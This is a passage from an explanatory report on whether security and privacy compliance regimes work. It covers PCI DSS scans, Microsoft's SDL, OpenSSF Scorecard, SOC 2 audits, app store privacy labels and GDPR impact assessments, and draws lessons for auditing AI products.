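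The certificates therefore overstated how safe the shop was, but the scans did make it safer. The researchers had to fix 21 flaws to satisfy the most thorough company. The other six planted flaws concerned stored data, such as storing the security codes from customers' cards. Remote scans cannot detect these, so for a small shop the only check is the owner's answer on the questionnaire.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan, covering 17 kinds of flaw, on 1,203 live websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one disqualifying flaw. That figure depends heavily on one flaw, found on 63% of the sites, where pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking for tampering. Only one of the six scanning companies had required sites to fix it. More obvious dangers were less common, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information unencrypted and 5% exposing a database.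 The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their scans, because the banks require it, but could not confirm this. They also had no comparison group of shops outside the scheme, so they could not tell whether certified shops were safer than they would otherwise have been.

A shop can also pass its annual assessment and then let its security slip. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses businesses against the standard, has published the share that fully comply when checked between annual assessments. That share was 7.5% in its 2013 report and 20% in its 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions, and had reached 55.4% by 2016, according to Information Security Buzz. It then fell for three reports in a row, to 27.9% in the 2020 edition, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. Verizon's clients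 change from year to year, which may explain some of these swings. Later results will be hard to compare with these because a stricter version of the standard took effect in April 2024, and organisations had until the end of March 2025 to comply with it.

Verizon's best evidence that compliance helps comes from its investigations of stolen card data. In its 2017 report, none of the organisations that had suffered a breach was fully compliant at the time. About half of the organisations Verizon assessed passed, so if compliance made no difference, some of the breached organisations would probably have been compliant too. But investigators who know a breach occurred will look hard for a failed control and usually find one. A recent certificate may also mean little. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and two months later a breach exposed 40 million cards.

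### Flaws in the standards themselves

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined what would happen if a company followed every line of a security standard. A breach at a certified company doesn't show this clearly, because the standard's defenders can argue that the company was not really following it. The researchers audited three American standards: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, and a standard for the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line and kept only the problems they all agreed on.

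They found 148 problems. Some rules would directly expose data, and others were impossible to enforce as written. Others left out steps needed for security, or were vague enough that one reasonable reading was unsafe. Common weaknesses included poorly defined time limits and an unclear division of responsibility. For example, a hypothetical rule to remove former employees' access "promptly" would let one company do it within the hour and another at the end of the month, and both could pass an audit.

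The researchers then asked four experts about 49 of the problems, prioritizing the riskiest. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. All four worked in compliance, so they had little reason to exaggerate the defects of the standards they worked with. But PCI DSS and the electricity standard each had only one expert, and a confirmed problem had not necessarily led to a breach. Stevens and colleagues also did not count the attacks the standards prevent, so their study cannot show whether companies would be safer without the standards.

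NIST has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to serve as audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors go through them line by line. This may be the most useful finding for AI. AWS's warning that its lens is not a compliance checklist may have as little effect, particularly if an auditor wants a checklist.

Flawed checklist items can also be hard to fix. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting problems with a standard to its maintainers, although their work did lead to one change in PCI DSS. A follow-up study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examined organisations that add their own security measures where they think the required ones fall short. These organisations treat the checklist as a minimum, and much of their security may come from measures it doesn't require.

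### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is closer to a vendor checklist than PCI DSS, which is an industry's rule for its members. Microsoft wrote the SDL for its own engineers and later published it for others. It grew out of a campaign Bill Gates began in 2002, after attacks on Windows had embarrassed the company, and became mandatory for most Microsoft products in 2004.

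Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) combines a list of steps with training, tools and a release review. Engineers take security training before they design anything. They then draw a "threat model", a diagram of how data moves through the product, and work out where an attacker could interfere. While writing the code, they avoid certain risky functions and run tools that search for common mistakes. Testers feed the program malformed input to see whether it crashes. Security specialists then review the work and can require the team to fix problems before release.

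Microsoft's own figures are encouraging. The company counted 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. Windows XP, released before the campaign began, had 119 in its first year. The difference was proportionally larger for Microsoft's database software. SQL Server 2005 had three vulnerabilities in its first three years, compared with 34 in the first three years of SQL Server 2000.

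These are changes in products, which makes them stronger evidence than anything Microsoft has published about the number of its responsible AI reviews. But compilers and testing tools also improved between the two versions of Windows, and Microsoft put far more money and senior attention into security. Vista also sold slowly, so attackers and researchers had less reason to study it. But many more people were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2002, which would tend to raise Vista's count. The figures make it likely that Microsoft's security effort as a whole worked, but they can't isolate the effect of the SDL's written process.

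They also concern only Microsoft's products. A company that downloads the SDL gets the list of steps and some free tools, but not the specialists or an executive who will support them when they delay a launch.

### Why better projects can report more flaws

Open-source software offers a larger sample, because anyone can inspect both the code and many of the developers' habits. In November 2020, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched Scorecard to do this automatically. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), the tool scored projects from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as having a second person review code changes and having a policy for reporting security flaws.

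The overall score is an average weighted by risk. Practices that the tool classes as critical have a weight of 10, and those it classes as high, medium and low risk have weights of 7.5, 5 and 2.5. If a project were rated on only two practices and scored 10 on a critical one and 0 on a low-risk one, its overall score would be (10 × 10 + 2.5 × 0) ÷ 12.5, or 8. If those two scores were reversed, the overall score would be 2.

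The tool leaves a practice out of the average when it can't determine whether a project follows it. This avoids penalising projects for work the tool can't detect, but it also means the score reflects only visible practices. Some of these have little to do with preventing flaws. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) explains that one check is whether the project has a clear open-source licence.

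*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared these scores with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in JavaScript and Python packages. Packages with better overall scores tended to have more reported vulnerabilities. The paper's models explained only about a tenth of the variation between packages, so the scores were of little use for predicting how many vulnerabilities a package would have reported.

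Good practices can accompany more reported flaws without causing them. A popular package is more likely to have several maintainers and careful review, and more people will examine it. A policy for reporting flaws makes it easier for those people to submit what they find. Some projects probably adopt better practices because someone has just found a serious flaw, so the reports come before the high score.

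Two hypothetical packages each contain 20 flaws. The first has thousands of users and a clear address for reports, so outsiders find 12 flaws, which the maintainers fix. The second has almost no users, and outsiders find two flaws, which are also fixed. The first package has six times as many reported vulnerabilities but only eight flaws left, compared with 18 in the second.

Judging AI products by counting complaints or incidents has the same problem. If the property website adds a button for reporting errors, as OpenAI's advice to developers would suggest, it will receive more reports of invented balconies even if the descriptions have improved. The test of payment scanners and the code review experiment avoid this problem by using planted flaws, so the researchers know how many there are to find.

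### SOC 2 reports and the business of fast compliance

Software companies that sell to other businesses often have to show a SOC 2 report before a customer will sign. In the report, an accountant following rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) states whether the company's controls over customers' data are well designed and working. The law does not require SOC 2, but a company without a report may lose the sale, so its managers have a direct commercial reason to get one. Practitioners say this kind of reason wins budgets for responsible AI.

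Dozens of companies now sell software that speeds up SOC reports. It can collect records automatically from a client's systems, which saves staff from submitting dozens of screenshots. Most of these companies are not accounting firms and can't sign the reports themselves, so some refer clients to a network of accountants. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours, and that an accountant who insists on a longer examination may lose the referrals. Terry O'Brien, a director at the auditing firm Schellman, said the cheapest reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it."

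O'Brien's firm competes with the cheap providers, but the AICPA has since treated the problem as real. Its peer review programme, in which accountants inspect one another's work, issued an alert in May 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the concern was that some firms' reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests were identical across clients. One file is often not enough to reveal this, according to the alert, so reviewers who see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, may now pull about five files from different partners and compare them.

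It is not clear how common bad reports are. The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) found that 12% of the engagements that peer reviewers examined in 2024 fell materially short of professional standards, but those engagements covered many kinds of accounting work. *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, a study by the advisory firm CBIZ, found that auditors gave a qualified opinion, meaning one with a stated reservation, in 10.9% of reports, up from 8% the year before. It also found reports in which the auditor had listed numerous failures and still given a clean opinion, so a customer who read only the opinion would miss the failures.

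The most serious recent accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sold fast compliance with the help of AI. In March 2026 an anonymous customer published *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an account compiled with users at other client companies. They alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. The customer also wrote that their own company could publish a web page of its security measures before doing any work, and that the page listed a test of data recovery the company had never run. The group also examined leaked reports and, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, alleged that 493 of 494 were nearly identical.

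Delve denied issuing fake reports. According to TechInformed, it said that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditors. It later offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. The accusations remain disputed. Similar wording does not prove fraud, because reports on the same criteria will share a lot of text, but identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

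By the customers' own account, the software was only part of the problem. The author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. It needed the report to close deals, and the buyers wanted a report for their files. When the company, the software maker and the auditor all benefit from a quick pass, it may take a suspicious buyer or a leak to expose a bad report. This is close to symbolic compliance, except that buyers rather than a regulator accept the documents.

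SOC 2 reports may soon cover AI. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed its first substantial rewrite of the SOC 2 criteria since 2017, which would add AI risks to many of the points auditors consider. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for a company that sells compliance software, notes that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that the new criteria would apply to examinations beginning on or after 31 December 2027. A buyer could then receive a report on a supplier's AI controls but still not know how carefully anyone checked them.

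### How far the comparison holds

Experience in security suggests that someone should test the companies that audit AI products. A researcher could build a version of the property website's application with 20 known faults, such as made-up parking spaces in listings and a setting that reveals past owners' names. Auditors could then examine it without knowing about the faults. The results would show which auditors find faults and which approve the product despite finding them. This would reveal more than comparing the auditors' reports. Rahaman and colleagues did the equivalent in security on a small budget.

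Penalties and rewards also need to depend on more than paperwork. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if they have adopted suitable security controls, such as NIST's framework. Such a law gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but it would also reward symbolic compliance if courts did not examine the systems that the documents describe.

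Some AI faults, such as describing a balcony that doesn't exist or obeying instructions hidden in an email, are similar enough to security flaws for the same methods to work. Everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, although passing a test once proves little because a language model may produce different text each time.

An open database is dangerous on almost any shopping website, and security specialists rate the severity of such flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10. The payment rules require the owner to fix any flaw that scores 4 or more. Many other harms have no agreed scale. For example, the harm from a description that makes some buyers feel unwelcome depends on who reads it, what other listings they see and how the agent uses it. A scanner would not have helped the engineers who disagreed about what made a set of photographs representative, because they had not settled what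 it should look for.

The right fix can also be less certain for a responsible AI problem than for a security flaw. Closing a database to the internet rarely makes a shop worse for legitimate users. When the property website stops its model from describing buyers, the phrase "young professionals" disappears from its listings, but so may the sentence telling a wheelchair user that the flat would suit them.

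## Evidence from privacy forms and privacy programmes

Privacy problems are less definite than security flaws but more definite than many harms of AI. A researcher can observe whether an app sends someone's location to an advertiser, but people disagree about when it should. Companies also manage privacy with much the same methods that AI vendors recommend, including forms, impact assessments and putting a member of staff in charge.

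### The forms behind app store labels

The closest parallel to a vendor checklist is the privacy form that Apple and Google require from developers who offer apps in their stores. Apple introduced its form in December 2020 and Google followed in 2022. The stores turn the answers into a short label so people can see what an app does with their data before they download it.

Suppose the property website releases an iPhone app that shows nearby flats on a map and displays advertisements. To complete Apple's form, the developer goes through 32 kinds of data, such as email addresses and precise location. For each kind the app collects, she chooses from six purposes, such as analytics or advertising by other companies. She also states whether the company links the data to the user's identity or uses it to track them.

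Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. Suppose a developer's app shows nearby flats on a map. She does not have to declare location for the map if the phone itself works out which flats are nearest. But she must declare location if the advertising software she added sends it to the software's maker, even though she did not write that code and may not know what it sends.

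Google's form covers 38 types of data and separates what an app collects from what it shares with others, according to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026). *KeyDroid* (2025) explains that developers must complete the form even if their apps collect no data, and that Google can block updates or remove an app if it finds discrepancies. Apple has said that it does not verify developers' answers, according to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022).

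Making the form compulsory got developers to complete it. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, tracked privacy labels in Apple's store. Apple required a label only when a developer released a new version of an app, so the share of apps with one rose gradually, from 42% in July 2021 to 86% in November 2025. In an earlier study that they cite, only 2.7% of apps had adopted labels voluntarily. Hugging Face's optional model cards have never been as common as Apple's labels are now.

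### How often the answers are wrong

Xiao and colleagues ran iPhone apps, recorded the data they sent and compared it with the apps' privacy labels. They started with 366,685 apps but concentrated on those that used sensitive functions or whose labels contradicted their privacy policies, so the rate of label errors they found does not apply to the whole store. In a check against manual testing, about nine in ten of the mismatches their program reported were real, but it missed about 40% of those that people found.

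*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the forms and privacy policies of games in Google's store, each installed more than a million times. If the two documents conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The researchers also searched the games' code for possible requests for sensitive data. The forms covered only 36.4% of these and the policies 66.8%, although some of this code may never run. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by observing Android apps as they ran.

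In 2024, Apple introduced the privacy manifest, a file that developers put inside an app in a fixed format that software can check. The newest measurement, *AVP-Inspect* (2026), compared the manifests of apps for the Vision Pro, Apple's headset, with what the apps did. Of the 324 apps, 84 had a manifest, and 23 of those declared no tracking but sent data to known tracking companies.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Apps | Share with a mismatch |
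|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple labels and data sent | 5,102, many of them chosen as suspicious | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Google forms and apps' behaviour | Nearly 5,000 | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | Google forms and privacy policies | 7,770 games | 53% |
| *AVP-Inspect* | Apple manifests and apps' behaviour | 84 | 49% |

An app counts as wrong in these figures even if only one answer is wrong, so the figures do not measure how serious the errors were. In Xiao and colleagues' study, developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as the phone's screen size or software version. Many users would not mind sharing this, although companies can combine such details to recognise a phone. Other errors were harder to excuse, such as the 347 cases in which developers said the data helped the app to function when it was actually used for advertising.

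### Why developers answer wrongly

Some developers may lie on privacy forms, but others try to answer accurately and fail. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in Apple's form for real apps they had built. The developers often misunderstood terms such as "data collection" and overlooked data that other companies' software collected.

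Those companies' guidance can mislead developers. Many of them publish instructions on how to fill in Apple's form for apps that contain their software. Xiao and colleagues compared 18 of these guides with the data the software sent, and found that nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. Flurry's analytics software, for example, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location. A developer who followed the guide would have published a false label. Customers of AI vendors face a similar risk when they copy statements about training data from a model card.

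Labels can also become outdated. Of the 926,240 apps that Alsahdi and colleagues tracked from 2021 to 2024, only 51,364 changed their label. The changes moved the label's broad categories closer to the privacy policy in 11,596 apps and further from it in 9,942. The policies are a poor standard of accuracy, because some are outdated or cover a dozen apps at once. But the nearly even split suggests developers were not systematically correcting their labels.

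Alsahdi and colleagues also received email replies from 128 developers and interviewed 19 of them. Most interviewees had no formal way to check a label. One said, "after it's approved by Apple we don't audit them ourselves", treating approval as proof of accuracy. At larger companies, lawyers or managers often filled in the form, and one developer did not check the labels on apps built at work because the legal team decided them. Few of the developers they emailed replied, and most who did worked alone or for small companies, so the study provides less evidence about large ones.

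Little in these accounts suggests that the form changed the apps. One developer switched from anonymous to targeted advertising because it paid more, and the label changed as a result. A few developers saw an advantage in collecting less data. One believed that Apple approved apps faster if they collected none, and another wanted to offer a privacy-friendly alternative to competitors. The form may have strengthened these preferences, but the developers might have collected little data even without it.

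### A restriction in the software

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that this changed tracking from something users had to switch off to something they had to allow. If a user refuses, the iPhone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. A developer cannot get the code by giving a different answer on a form.

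*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new privacy rules. The rules stopped apps from collecting the advertising identifier without permission, as Apple had promised. But the average number of tracking libraries, software that sends data to advertising and analytics companies, stayed about the same.

Many apps still collected enough other information about a phone to recognise it, a technique called fingerprinting. If few phones share a particular combination of model, language, time zone and free storage, for example, an advertiser can guess fairly reliably that two visits with that combination came from the same phone. Apple forbids fingerprinting, but it can't block access to all of these details because apps need some of them for ordinary purposes. The researchers found apps that used fingerprinting to generate a shared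 identifier, using code on a company's servers, where Apple could not see it.

The *Washington Post* and the company behind the ad blocker Lockdown ran a separate test in 2021 with similar results, according to CPO Magazine's *Investigation Finds Apple App Tracking Rules May Be Ineffective*. Apple had issued two rules to the same developers at the same time. Apps generally obeyed the rule on the advertising identifier, which the phone enforced, but several popular ones ignored the ban on fingerprinting, which depended on developers' cooperation.

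Later evidence suggests that the restriction did not make apps rely less on data. The economist Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years after the change. According to PPC Land, the expected move from advertising to paid apps did not happen, and data collection increased. Developers may have collected more data themselves to replace what they had lost, or collection may have been growing anyway.

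Apple's restriction also did not cover some of Apple's own tracking, or companies' tracking of users within their own apps. A vendor can be as selective when it builds a rule into its software as when it writes one in a document. Building rules into software also works only for things that software can identify, which excludes many questions of fairness.

### Two accounts of privacy staff

Many companies manage privacy with a privacy officer as well as forms. The officer's position resembles that of someone in charge of responsible AI. Two bodies of research have produced different conclusions about how much these officers achieve.

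The legal scholars Bamberger and Mulligan give the more favourable account. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. They later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and spoke to engineers at the same companies and to regulators. Their *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* reports almost 100 interviews in all. Privacy officers had the most power, and the most say in company strategy, in Germany and the United States.

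This was surprising because the two countries had very different laws. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*, both had regulation that left a good deal open to interpretation. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to set up compliance processes instead of making privacy part of their work, possibly because a company can finish a detailed list of duties and stop. But if the law bans "unfair" practices, the company has to predict what a regulator will object to, so it needs someone who understands both the regulator and the products.

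Edelman's theory would predict symbolic compliance under such vague laws, but perhaps less where regulators examine what companies do. Bamberger and Mulligan studied only five countries, so they could not separate the effect of regulation from other national differences.

Waldman, also a legal scholar, was much more pessimistic. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell privacy software, and studied product demonstrations and industry literature. He argued that companies and others were mistaking training, audits and paper trails for compliance with the law. His book *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review in Jotwell, it shows how technology companies limit the influence of employees who care about privacy and use their work for the company's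 own ends.

In an interview with TeachPrivacy, Waldman said that most privacy professionals mean well but that their companies train them into habits that only look protective. If he is right, interviews with privacy officers are unreliable evidence, because an officer could sincerely report having influence when their work had little effect on products.

Both accounts could be true, partly because the researchers studied different people. Bamberger and Mulligan started with privacy officers whom their peers admired, so they were likely to see privacy programmes at their best. Waldman focused more on engineers and on the companies selling compliance. Both accounts could even be true of the same company. Its privacy officer might persuade the board not to sell customers' location data, while its engineers add new tracking software after filling in a form that nobody reads.

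The timing also differs. Bamberger and Mulligan published *Privacy in Europe* while the EU was still debating the GDPR, whereas Waldman wrote after it had given companies many more documents to produce. Neither account is based on measurements of what products did with people's data, so neither can show how often an officer's influence affected the product.

### Impact assessments under the GDPR

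Waldman counted impact assessments among the empty symbols, but a critic quoted in Axios's *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) said it would be "a false conclusion" to say they were not working. The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The company describes what it will do with the data, assesses the risks to people and chooses measures to reduce them.

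For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025, recruiting them through their own contacts and referrals. Most of the participants worked in Europe. Their experience ranged from two or three assessments to several hundred.

Half of the participants described a short screening test that decides whether a project needs a full assessment. The test can miss risky projects. One participant warned against asking only whether a project uses personal data, because a team can answer no without realising that some of its information counts. Asking about specific types of data, such as names or fingerprints, makes that mistake less likely. AI vendors' forms can have the same weakness if they ask whether a product is "high-risk" without listing the uses that qualify.

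The law expects an assessment before a company starts using the data, but several participants said companies mostly do it as an afterthought, when the design is harder to change. Twelve participants described the assessment as separate from the company's other processes, such as project management, while nine had built it into them.

The assessments also varied in quality. Twelve participants had no explicit standard for a good assessment, and nine judged quality by completeness. Eleven said they rarely or never consulted the people whose data was involved. Large vendors sometimes supply ready-made assessments of their own products, which can save customers a lot of time. But one participant found these too thin to accept, and another thought vendors often kept them vague on purpose.

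Wairimu and colleagues planned to ask whether assessments had led to changes in the systems, but they do not report how often this happened. Their closest evidence is about follow-up on the measures that assessments recommend. Of the 11 participants who discussed checking whether anyone had carried these out, six followed up. Four others could see little or nothing of what happened next, or took no part in it. One participant's organisation let projects go ahead while it was still working on the measures, as long as it recorded that it had temporarily accepted the risk. Microsoft's and AWS's documents allow similar exceptions.

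The interviewees are privacy professionals describing their own field, and companies without one may do worse. The interviews show that some assessments lead to follow-up and others are filed without any, but not which is more common.

### Discretion, authority and outside checks

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that it helps if a regulator can look beyond the paperwork. The GDPR gives regulators a chance to do so, because a company must consult them if its assessment still shows a high risk after it has chosen its safeguards. Only three of Wairimu and colleagues' 26 participants discussed this step. Seven thought enforcement was weak, and some had never seen a regulator follow up on an assessment. One wanted a deadline for regulators' replies because staff shortages caused long delays. A regulator with broad powers but too few staff may leave companies to judge their own work.

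The person who conducts the assessment also needs some power over the project. One participant, a head of privacy and AI governance, blocked activities whose risks were too high. At another organisation, a team that could not reduce a high risk in time had to ask senior leaders to accept it formally. This makes it harder for a product manager to hide the problem, though it doesn't guarantee a safer product. Outside advisers had less power. One said that the client decided how to resolve conflicts, and that completed assessments were set aside and forgotten.

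The best example of checking by someone other than the author came from a Dutch adviser who assessed cloud providers for many organisations. Together, these customers had enough bargaining power to win the right to audit a provider. Independent auditors could then check whether it deleted data on time and whether anyone had looked at data without good reason. The property website could not demand such audits from its AI vendor on its own, but a trade association of property websites might be able to.

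Software can do some of the checking with less human effort. *Matcha* (2024) describes a tool that examines an app's code while the developer fills in Google's form. In tests with developers, the tool made the forms more accurate. Apple's programming software can also produce a report on an app's privacy practices, which one developer used to correct a label. Alsahdi and colleagues suggest that Apple compare these reports with the labels and ask developers about any differences.

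Apple's attention alone may have led some developers to change their privacy labels. Between May 2023 and January 2024, as Apple announced its privacy manifests, the share of apps that had ever changed their label rose from 2.9% to 5.2%. But the errors in the Vision Pro manifests suggest that putting answers in a format software can check is not enough if the store does not act on the results. An AI vendor could compare the uses its customers declare with the requests that reach its models, and act on any mismatch. This would probably catch a customer who declared a property website but used the model to screen tenants.
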